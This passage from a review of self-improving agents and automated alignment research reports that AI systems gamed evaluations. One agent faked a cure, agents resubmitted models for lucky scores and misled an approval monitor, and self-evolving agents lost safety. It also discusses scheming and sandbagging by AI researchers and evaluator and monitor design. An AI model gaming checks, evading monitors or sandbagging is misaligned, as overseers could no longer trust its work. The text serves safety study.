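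Conditions for catching the false cure were unusually favourable, though. The researchers knew which fault they were looking for, and a perfect score after two changes attracts attention. A false cure with an ordinary score might have gone unnoticed while the search built on it. Zhang and colleagues also warn that repeated self-modification could produce code too complicated for people to understand. Even a complete lineage could then be of little use to a reviewer.

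### Scoring safety and fixing the evaluator

Besides scoring safety and transparency, Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the system safety principles from the start, in the manner of Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow written principles. The difficulty is making sure the system keeps them. One option they mention is a part that can't be modified and that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system. They did not build one, and they give the idea only a few words.

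If the search averages the safety score with a programming score, a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. An agent that goes from 50% to 60% on programming and from 100% to 95% on safety raises its average from 75% to 77.5%, so the search prefers it. A minimum safety standard would prevent this trade. It could work like the existing standard for code editing in step 5 of the algorithm, which keeps an agent that can no longer edit code out of the archive, however well it does otherwise.

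The hallucination experiment shows that making the evaluator unmodifiable is not enough, although it would stop an agent from improving its score by rewriting the rules. The agents could neither edit nor see the automatic check, yet agent 114 got a perfect score without solving the hallucination problem. A fixed evaluator keeps making the same mistakes, and a long enough search will probably find some of them.

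The proposal would be stronger if the evaluator collected its own evidence as far as possible, because locking the scoring code gives little protection if the evaluated agent controls the code's inputs. "Unmodifiable" should also mean that agents can't change the evaluator but people can. Otherwise the researchers could not have repaired the check after finding the false cure. The power to halt the system is useful only if the evaluator detects the problem, which it fails to do when a cure is false.

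### Hyperagents, where the improvement procedure is editable too

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions that tell o1 how to find the next improvement, and no agent can change them. Fixed instructions work for programming because an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing itself. They would not work for poetry, since writing better poems doesn't help an agent edit code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues therefore made the improvement procedure editable too in *Hyperagents* (2026).

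A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, such as grading an answer, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including itself. The meta agent's initial instruction is just to modify any part of the code. The archive and outer search are much the same as before.

The researchers tried the system on two tasks together. In one, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In the other, it writes the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the median scores over five runs of 100 iterations, on tasks held back from the search.

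| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Original, with instructions adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting agent got zero for paper review only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the right format. Hyperagents did at least as well as the version adapted by hand, without anyone rewriting the instructions for each task, but their advantage was not statistically significant. On the full Polyglot benchmark, they improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original system's.

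Some of the changes to the improvement procedure are useful for safety as well as performance. The meta agents built tools to track scores across generations and a memory to record what had worked. One agent noticed that its paper reviewer was accepting 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. After a correction, accuracy rose to 63%. The same tools and memory could help an agent notice other kinds of bad behaviour, if the behaviour shows up in data it can see.

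Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the improvement procedure had improved. They took meta agents from the finished runs and had them improve a new task agent that grades solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. These meta agents raised the task agent's score from zero to 0.620 within 50 iterations, whereas the original meta agent typically made no progress. This is evidence of effective recursion, in which a revised procedure yields better successors, and not just of structural recursion. However, the comparison matched only the number of iterations, and a revised agent can make more model calls in each one.

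The advantage also shrank with time. In 200-iteration runs where the meta agents could keep changing, transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and the starting agent reached 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant. Progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations in these experiments, and the researchers say they have not shown that self-improvement accelerates or continues without limit.

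A hyperagent has fewer places to build in safety than the original system. In the original system, people could have added a safety requirement to the instructions for choosing improvements, and every later agent would have received it. In a hyperagent, those instructions are part of the editable program, so a later version can weaken or drop them. Lasting constraints have to come from outside that program, chiefly from the evaluator and the rules of the outer search. Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that as these systems become more powerful, safety depends increasingly on how well the evaluation measures what people want.

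The researchers kept the evaluator, the task data and the foundation model out of the agents' reach, partly to prevent objective hacking. They also hid the test tasks, but acknowledge that this does not stop agents from exploiting weaknesses in the training score. Their fixed evaluator is close to the one suggested in the earlier paper, but it only scores agents and cannot independently halt the system. They recommend varied and regularly updated evaluations, together with human oversight.

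At the same time, the Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes the system's fixed parts as a limit and names editable evaluation as a direction for future work. In a preliminary experiment, agents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents. Starting from random choice, they developed rules that balanced choosing high-scoring agents against exploring neglected branches. The average score on the two tasks was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the rule written by people, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

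Letting the system modify its selection rule has so far brought no clear gain in performance, and it could weaken a safety evaluator even if the evaluator stays the same. The evaluator might correctly give an agent a low safety score, but a rewritten selection rule could still choose that agent as a parent. An unmodifiable evaluator is therefore effective only if the rule for handling agents that fail is also unmodifiable.

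Other developers may make different choices about what an agent can edit. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, use a similar pair of agents to design optimisation algorithms, with one agent editing both its partner and itself. They list the evaluation protocol among the project's source files, all of which they describe as editable. Unless something locks the evaluation files while the system runs, the agents could raise their scores by changing the test instead of the algorithm.

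## AI systems that do safety research

The Darwin Gödel Machine tried to fix a fault in its own code. An AI agent can also work on other models' faults, much as a human researcher does, by reading earlier papers, devising a training method, running the experiment and deciding what to try next. Some researchers propose that agents do a large part of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend.

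The main argument for using AI systems to do safety research is speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that AI systems can speed up work on both AI capabilities and safety. If they speed up only capabilities work, while safety still depends on a small number of comparatively slow people, those people will probably run out of time. Carlsmith also thinks that an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts would be much easier to build than a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person), and could then help with that harder problem.

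In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, described an AI system that does safety research as a "minimum viable product" for alignment. In 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever started a team at OpenAI to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and Leike moved to Anthropic, which had its own programme of experiments by 2026. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce failures such as political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a second experiment in April, and a larger one followed in August.

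### Learning from a weaker teacher

Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the April experiment in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. A weak model labels some training data, often wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn the task from those labels. This stands in for people supervising AI systems that are cleverer than they are. The score is the share of the performance gap that a training method recovers:

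score = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that brings the student to 75% scores 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75.

The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

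The 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. They exploited this in ways the researchers had not foreseen, such as keeping the luckiest of many training runs. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks. The best one worked on both mathematics and coding, but the other worked only on mathematics. When they used one of the leading methods to train Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

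In the same experiment, agents that each started from a different research direction did better than agents left to choose their own, most of which soon converged on a few similar ideas. But Wen and colleagues doubt that an evolutionary search is the best way to keep ideas varied. If a promising method fails because of one bad setting, an evolutionary search records only the low score and may abandon the whole approach, whereas an agent can read the training logs, correct the setting and try again. Their evidence for this comes from development runs, not a controlled comparison.

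### Ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes the August experiment, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on the newer Claude Opus 4.8 repair specific faults. They chose ten failures that researchers already knew how to measure and, for each one, a small open model with plenty of room to improve.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Target model |
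|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | Under pressure, states what it otherwise treats as false | Gemma-2-2B |
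| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people according to their group | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |

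Each failure had its own run:

1. Four agents survey the literature and write up known methods as short recipes.
2. Five research agents start work in parallel. Each reads the survey and a shared leaderboard, and chooses a method to try.
3. The agent writes a short paper explaining the method. It does this before seeing any results, so it can't adjust the explanation afterwards.
4. A monitor, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects any method that uses test data or copies a stronger model's answers.
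5. The agent trains the target model for about half an hour on one graphics processor.
6. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result, with the code, where all five agents can read it. The agent returns to step 2.

A run lasted up to 48 hours. The shared record of results resembles the archive in an open-ended search, because any agent can build on any earlier method. But the agents didn't explore very widely. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on earlier published work. Chen and colleagues tried accepting only proposals that a judge model rated as surprising. For power seeking, this rule produced a model that was much safer in later audits, but for sycophancy the result was worse than without it.

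The agents tried to raise the target model's scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The result on each benchmark is the improvement divided by the gap between the original score and a perfect one. For example, a model that improves from 40% to 70% gains 30 of the 60 missing points, for a result of 0.5. The overall score is the geometric mean of these results, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product.

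Suppose one method covers 50%, 50% and 2% of the distance on three benchmarks, and another covers 30% on each. The first has the higher ordinary average, 34% compared with 30%, but its geometric mean is only about 17%, so the second method scores higher. A method that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks gets an overall score of zero.

This strictness was important. When Chen and colleagues had agents work on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the best method covered 71% of the distance on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. A team that measures a fault in only one way is likely to improve the score without fixing the fault.

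### How well the repairs held

For each failure, the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures. The repairs also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The researchers then ran audits with Petri, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge, and the repaired models did better than the originals on almost every failure. The Petri audits are the strongest of the three tests because the researchers had not used them to choose the methods.

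The gains varied greatly. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception (the paper's appendix gives 82% for the best method). On sycophancy, the best method closed 26% of the gap.

A higher benchmark score didn't always mean a safer model. Chen and colleagues audited four of the deception methods, from the bottom of the leaderboard to the top, using Petri, which rates harmful behaviour from 1 to 10. The untrained model scored 7.5. The lowest-ranked method raised this slightly to 8.1, while a middle-ranked method lowered it to 5.4 and the winning method to 5.7. The winner's higher benchmark score therefore brought no measurable safety gain over the middle-ranked method. Prompt injection showed a similar pattern, though two failures are too few to say how general it is.

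The repairs also had side effects. The researchers disqualified any method that clearly damaged general knowledge, school mathematics or the ability to follow detailed instructions, but instruction-following still fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. These models passed because each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so the check could miss a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points, even though a developer would care about a loss of 10.

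In a larger experiment, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve did the same with a 72-billion-parameter model. Here the researchers also rejected any version that refused harmless requests, or showed signs of recognising the audit, more often than the original did. The average harm score fell from 6.2 to 4.9 for the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 for the larger.

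Without the refusal check, the agents would have appeared to solve much of the problem by making the model less useful. The version of the 32-billion-parameter model that looked safest scored 48 out of 100 for overall improvement, but it refused too often to pass the check. The best version that passed scored 22. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 had failed the refusal check.

All of these agents were stronger than the models they repaired, but developers will often need a model to help train a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues made a first attempt at this by giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8 to train. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 assembled 2,400 training examples that brought the early version to 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. That is impressive for so little data, but the early version had already had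 some safety-related training, and Sonnet 5 had spent those 60 hours optimising for the same audit that measured its success.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers to propose methods. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The research team then implemented the ideas and scored them on the benchmarks the agents had used.

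The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake that idea. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison, mainly because the human researchers only wrote a proposal and never saw a result. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and learned from each score. An experienced researcher whose idea failed on one benchmark would normally find out why and fix it.

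Choosing the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. As an invented example, suppose that all 150 methods were equally good and that random error typically moved each score by 3 points. The highest score would then be about 8 points too high, compared with about 3 points for the best of four. The agents' success on the unseen benchmark and in the Petri audits shows that their methods worked, but not how much better those methods were than the human ideas.

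On deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea were very similar. Both took the model's own answer to a neutral question and trained the model to give the same answer when someone pressed it to say something else. Both also guarded against a side effect, a model that contradicts everything. The agent's version included the kind of refinement that many rounds of testing can produce. It used pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so the model had to learn to respond to the truth of the statement.

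The researchers then tested whether starting from a human idea helped. Thirty runs that started from one did about as well as thirty that didn't. Both sets of runs still drew on human work, because the agents read the human literature first and people had chosen the benchmarks. In a separate test on sycophancy, agents without internet access covered 29% of the distance with a literature survey and 21% without one, though each figure comes from a single run.

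So the experiment is better evidence that agents can search cheaply and persistently than that they have superior ideas. Chen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the main questions from two unpublished conference papers, so the agent could not have found the answers online. They gave the agent six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to graphics processors for each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agent's papers.

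One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data, which is not specifically a safety question.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed eleven collaborators beforehand, and nine had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

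The reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. They found the initial hypotheses reasonable, but the work went wrong when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways to detect unfamiliar data, found that none worked, and argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap".

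The agents also had AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in up to fifteen rounds of revision. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but did not rethink the project, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When the researchers repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, it used up its budget in just over two days but otherwise made many of the same mistakes.

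Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Newer models may not repeat these failures, and the team plans to rerun the experiment with some of them, including Claude Opus 5. Still, the reviewers' objections were basic, and the team has published the reviews.

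Opus 4.8 did well for Chen and colleagues but badly for Kirgis and colleagues, so the difference must come largely from the task. An obvious explanation is that the agents could tell immediately from a benchmark score which methods to abandon, but had to use their own judgement on an open question. However, Chen and colleagues also kept the best of about 150 attempts, while Kirgis and colleagues judged a single paper on each question. A fairer comparison would give the agents many attempts at an open question, although people would then have to review every paper.

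### Checking work that nobody can score

The two rejected papers were at least easy to recognise as bad. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, is about research that looks convincing but is wrong. Developers will know they have a problem if agents find no way to make the next model safe, but they may go ahead with confidence if the agents produce a persuasive solution with a hidden mistake. This can happen even when no agent intends harm.

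The summary published by the UK AI Security Institute gives four reasons why this could be worse with AI researchers than with human ones:

- Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that reviewers miss.
- Agents may make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers have no practice in spotting.
- Some of their arguments may be too difficult for people to evaluate.
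- Agents with the same weights and training data may all make the same mistake.

Adding reviewers helps more when their errors are independent. Suppose each of three reviewers misses a certain flaw 20% of the time. If they err independently, all three will miss it only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three could miss it nearly 20% of the time.

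Chen and colleagues reply that their task is comparatively safe to automate, because benchmarks chosen in advance measure whether a repair works. The blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, puts this more strongly, contrasting an "objective benchmark" with a "fallible human". But people choose the benchmarks and models score many of the answers, and both are fallible. The paper's title, which has "well-characterized" in place of "reliably", better describes what the experiment supports.

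Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people check it. The table shows which kinds the experiments cover.

| Kind of research | How people check it | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | See whether a score has improved | Wen and colleagues, Chen and colleagues |
| "Normal science" | Compare ideas with experiments, predictions and mathematics | Kirgis and colleagues |
| Conceptual research | Mostly think and argue about it | None of these |

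Conceptual research is the hardest to automate safely, such as deciding whether an argument for a system's safety has overlooked a way the system could fail. Carlsmith compares such work to philosophy and futurism, where people have a poor record of reaching agreement.

His main reply is that much alignment research is normal science, which people are fairly good at checking. Developers could automate that part first, then use the agents to improve the methods for checking everything else. One such method is to train an AI on easy problems, test it on harder ones that people can still check, and use the results to judge how far to trust it on problems they can't. Wen and colleagues chose their problem partly for this reason, but they didn't get a clear gain on Anthropic's production system, which suggests that much work remains.

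Carlsmith also points out that the agents need only match the best human researchers, whose work other people can already evaluate. But he concedes that evaluating a human's work is easier, because reviewers usually know that a human colleague is trying to do good work. With an AI, they may have to judge from the work alone.

Some help should come from industry, because companies that want AI to do biology or design products also have to tell good work from bad. Carlsmith thinks this is only partly reassuring. A company can try again after a failed training run, but it might not get a second attempt after a mistake in the safety case for a dangerous system. Industry's solutions could also arrive too late, after AI systems have become much more powerful.

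The results of Kirgis and colleagues are a problem for this plan, since the agents failed at normal science, where Carlsmith wants to begin. They don't refute it, because he expects AI systems to reach expert level eventually and is mainly concerned with what happens then. The expert reviewers also rejected bad work, as the plan requires. But each review took days of an expert's time, which may be a bigger obstacle.

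### A researcher that fails on purpose

The discussion so far has assumed that the agents are trying to do the research well. Carlsmith also considers scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers to gain power. Such an AI might plant errors in its research or sandbag (deliberately perform below its ability). It could do excellent work in biology and poor work on safety, so progress in other fields would no longer offer much reassurance about its safety research. It could also behave well whenever people were studying how far to trust it.

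Carlsmith sees three ways forward. Scheming might not arise in the models that developers want to use. If it does, developers might detect and prevent it. If that fails, they could still try to get good research out of a scheming AI, which he calls "quite scary" because it would require very strong checks on the research.

None of the experiments tests any of these, though Chen and colleagues did check for cheating. After each run, a separate monitor scanned the agents' records, and Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each flagged record in full. The review confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents had imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the monitor that approves proposals. None of the winning methods the researchers reported involved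 cheating.

The true rate may be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed only the records that the monitor had flagged, and the agents were based on the same model. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. These were also attempts to get a better score than the work deserved, whereas a scheming researcher might want a lower score.

Sandbagging is harder to catch because it need not break any rule. An agent can leave out its best idea and submit a mediocre one with honest code and an accurate paper. On a benchmark, another model or a human researcher may get a higher score, which would show that more was possible. Conceptual research has no such score, so reviewers would have to recognise that a better idea existed without having seen it.

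## Whether safety survives when agents improve themselves

An agent that improves itself can become less safe without scheming or being attacked. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this "misevolution". They looked for it in the model's weights and in the agent's memory, tools, and workflow (how the system arranges several calls to a model).

### Weights, memory, tools and workflow

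In Absolute Zero, a model writes programming puzzles, solves them, and learns from running the code. Shao and colleagues compared four Qwen2.5 models before and after this training. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter coding model improved from 54% to 73% on a mathematics test, but its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 31% to 0.6%. When the researchers repeated the training and measured safety every ten steps, they found that it declined gradually.

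The puzzles contained nothing harmful. The original coding model scored 70.5% on HarmBench. Its score fell to 63.5% after Absolute Zero, and to 52% when it was instead trained simply to imitate the correct solutions. Shao and colleagues therefore suspect that the pressure to do well at the task, rather than the content of the data, caused the drop. They call this test preliminary.

An agent that operates a computer also became less safe after training on harder tasks that it set itself based on its recent failures. It completed 39.5% of risky tasks before this training and 55.3% afterwards. Part of the rise could be greater skill, since an agent needs to be able to use the software to do much harm with it. But the agent also attempted unsafe actions more often in most categories, and it stopped avoiding phishing sites.

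SE-Agent, a coding agent, writes down strategies from past attempts without changing its model's weights. Its success rate on 50 ordinary software problems rose from 46% to 60%. With these notes in its prompt, its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The new prompt also told the agent to use the notes to complete its current task, which may explain some of the change.

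An agent can also learn from its memory to pursue the wrong goal. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a short history in which a bad shortcut had earned high ratings. In one case, a customer asked what the exchange policy was and the agent issued a refund. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the shortcut in 39 cases and GPT-5 in 14, while no model took it without the history.

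Because the researchers wrote these histories to be misleading, the results don't show how often an agent would acquire such a memory by itself. In a simulation of 100 customer conversations, one agent did. Its behaviour was stable for 50 rounds, so a test at round 50 would have given no warning, but it became much worse after the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

To test how safely agents reuse tools they have built, Shao and colleagues used 25 pairs of tasks. The first task gave the agent a reason to build a reusable tool, and the second was a riskier job for the same tool. Eight models acted unsafely in 56% to 76% of the second tasks, either because the tool had a security flaw or because the agent used a sound tool carelessly. In a separate example, an agent built a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records,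 leaving in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. These rates are worrying, but we can't tell whether reusing tools made the agents less safe without a comparison with agents that write new code for every task.

AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, raised a model's accuracy on programming exercises from 81.6% to 93.3%, but the model's refusal rate for malicious-code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow, which looks harmless, has the model answer three times and then picks one answer in a final step. That step tended to choose the more detailed program, even when it was more harmful.

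Simple arithmetic could account for a fall of this size. If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the final step preferred any program to a refusal, the system would refuse only when all three attempts did, or 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time. (Three attempts by one model at the same request are not really independent, so the close match with 5.6% is partly luck.)

The remedies helped, but none fully restored the original level of safety.

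| What changed | Measure | Before | After self-improvement | With remedy | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (7B base model) | Safe responses | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% | Further training on 1,000 pairs of responses |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | Instruction to treat memories only as reference |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | Instruction not to pick unsafe answers |

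The memory instruction did not measurably reduce performance, as SE-Agent still solved 60% of the software problems. The further training needs extra computation, outside data and human supervision, so the system is no longer improving entirely by itself. The weakness of the workflow instruction is that someone has to find the dangerous step before they can add a warning to it.

### Harmless experience is enough

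The SE-Agent experiment did not show whether the notes themselves reduced safety or any longer prompt would have. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents performed only harmless tasks, either on websites or in a simulated household, and stored what they learned. One system extracted reusable routines from a fixed set of past tasks, while the other kept adding lessons as it worked. For each new task, the agent retrieved the three most relevant items. The underlying models' weights never changed.

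The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks. With the fixed memory, the attack success rate rose for all seven models on all three safety benchmarks. For the growing memory, they added a control that replaced the stored experience with an equal length of additional system instructions. The table gives attack success rates on BrowserART, a benchmark of harmful browser tasks.

| Model | No experience | With harmless experience | Longer instructions, no experience |
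|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The longer instructions made little difference, so most of the rise must come from the content of the experience. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour. The retrieved items mostly described how to get things done, such as opening a cupboard and putting something inside, and contained little about when to stop. For example, a routine for lighting a stove becomes harmful when someone asks the agent to start a fire.

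In the household tests, 18% to 39% of these switches happened because the stored examples showed the agent the correct output format. Until then, only a formatting error had stopped it from completing the harmful task. The agent did become more dangerous, but these cases aren't evidence that it became less cautious.

Retrieving more items raised the attack success rate further, and safety showed no sign of recovering in runs of more than 800 steps. Zhao and colleagues also tried mixing in experience from 50 harmful tasks. Storing successful completions of those tasks reduced safety further, but storing refusals, even alongside completions, removed most of the rise in attack success rate. The agent then succeeded at fewer harmless tasks, a drawback that the simple instruction Shao and colleagues tried did not have.

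### How small risks add up

Even a process that rarely damages safety can do so if it runs for long enough. Suppose each accepted change has a 1% chance of breaking some safety property without anyone noticing. The chance that a lineage still has the property after n changes is 0.99^n. After 80 changes, that is about 0.45, so about 55% of lineages would have lost it.

The calculation assumes that each change has the same 1% risk, whatever happened before, and that no later change repairs the damage. In the last column below, a damaged lineage instead has a 20% chance of repair at each later change.

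| Accepted changes | Damaged, no repair | Damaged, 20% chance of repair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 4% |
| 40 | 33% | 5% |
| 80 | 55% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 5% |

With repair, the share of damaged lineages levels off at 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.20) ≈ 4.8%. Without repair, developers would have to reduce the risk per change to about 0.064%, or 1 in 1,560, to keep the share below 5% after 80 changes. By the rule of three, showing that the risk is that low would take about 4,700 changes in a row with no damage. A moderately good recovery process may well be easier to build than an almost perfect filter.

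Independence is unlikely to hold exactly. If half of all lineages have no risk of damage and the other half have a 2% risk per change, the average risk is still 1% per change, but only 40% of lineages are damaged after 80 changes. Lineages in the same archive also share ancestors, so one early mistake can damage many of them.

### The same archive under different admission rules

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who are not the group that built the Darwin Gödel Machine, studied recovery in detail in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. Their experiments evolve small programs that must respect permissions when they read data, write files, use tools or act on a user's consent. Each run starts with a correct program, called the "founder". In every generation, a language model proposes two revisions, usually to make the program use fewer resources without breaking any rule. The system then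 chooses between the current program and the two revisions.

An independent record of each program's actions shows whether it did anything without permission. A program must also complete all permitted work to count as fully correct, so it can't pass by refusing everything.

The main incentive is to skip permission checks. In one version of the task, a full check uses 12 units and looking up a permission's version number uses 1. A program can use fewer units by remembering the last answer and repeating the full check only when the version number changes. This shortcut passed all the initial tests.

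After four generations, Zhang and colleagues changed the rules. In one variant, a permission depended on another further up a chain, and cancelling the upper one did not change the lower one's version number. Programs using the shortcut therefore kept acting on permissions that were no longer valid. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 became unsafe, although every founder was still correct. Programs optimised by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to skip permitted work instead, and those optimised by Qwen3 Coder remained correct.

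An archive may contain a safe program that the system never chooses. To test this, the researchers varied whether the system used old scores or current tests to choose which program to edit. They did the same for the choice of which program to run. The table shows the results for 72 histories after ten generations.

| Choice of program to edit | Choice of program to run | Unsafe | Fully correct |
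|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | Old scores | 22 | 32 |
| Current tests | Old scores | 22 | 32 |
| Old scores | Current tests | 0 | 72 |
| Current tests | Current tests | 0 | 72 |

Only the rule for choosing what to run made a difference on these tests. Across all generations after the change, the system that used old scores for both choices ran an unsafe program 132 times. In 123 of those cases, the editor had already produced a new version that passed, but the system didn't run it.

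A second experiment used parts of existing search systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine's rules for updating its archive. In 22 of 48 histories, selection by old scores kept choosing the same unsafe program through 100 rounds of editing, although each of those archives contained a correct one. In one history, the program from round 3 stayed in use because of its old score, while correct programs from rounds 9 and 13 went unused. Once the scores were updated, selection switched immediately to the program from round 13. The researchers supplied the tasks and the rule for choosing what to run, so the experiment doesn't show that this failure occurred in the original Darwin Gödel Machine.

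Current tests detect only the faults they cover. When Zhang and colleagues tried new combinations of events on the same 48 archives, 6 of the programs chosen by current tests were unsafe, compared with 24 of those chosen by old scores. One faulty program that survived the score update handled single requests correctly but confused two requests when they alternated.

### Why rejection does not restore safety

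A test can correctly reject an unsafe program without stopping it from running. If the current program and both proposed revisions fail the test, many systems keep the current program by default because nothing better is available. Zhang and colleagues compared this "keep" rule with one that returns to the founder, the program the system started from.

The experiment started from 42 programs that had already failed and gave both rules the same two proposals and test results. All three candidates failed in 6 cases with GPT-5.6 Sol as editor and in 8 with Sonnet 4.5. In all 14 cases, the keep rule left an unsafe program running, while returning to the founder restored safety. This follows almost directly from the two rules, so the useful finding is how often all three candidates fail, even with strong editors.

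An unsafe program can also keep running for a long time when the editor is weaker. In 198 longer histories, Zhang and colleagues counted 346 generations in which an unsafe program ran after full testing had begun. In every one, the tests had rejected all three candidates and the keep rule had retained the existing code. Qwen3 Coder was the editor in 345 of these generations.

Returning to an earlier version works only if that version is safe under current conditions. For each history, the researchers took the latest program that had passed all the tests before the rule change. After the change, 20 of these 72 programs were unsafe and another 15 had other errors. The researchers therefore recommend "validated rollback", which runs the current tests on an old version before restoring it and pauses the system if no old version passes.

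The pause matters when every stored version is out of date. In another experiment, a new requirement made all the programs in 24 histories invalid, including the founders. The editor found a repair within one generation in 23 histories and within two in the other. During that extra generation, an unsafe program ran under the keep rule, while work stopped under the other rule. A pause of one generation seems a minor drawback, but it could be much longer if the editor were worse at finding repairs.

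### Which version to repair

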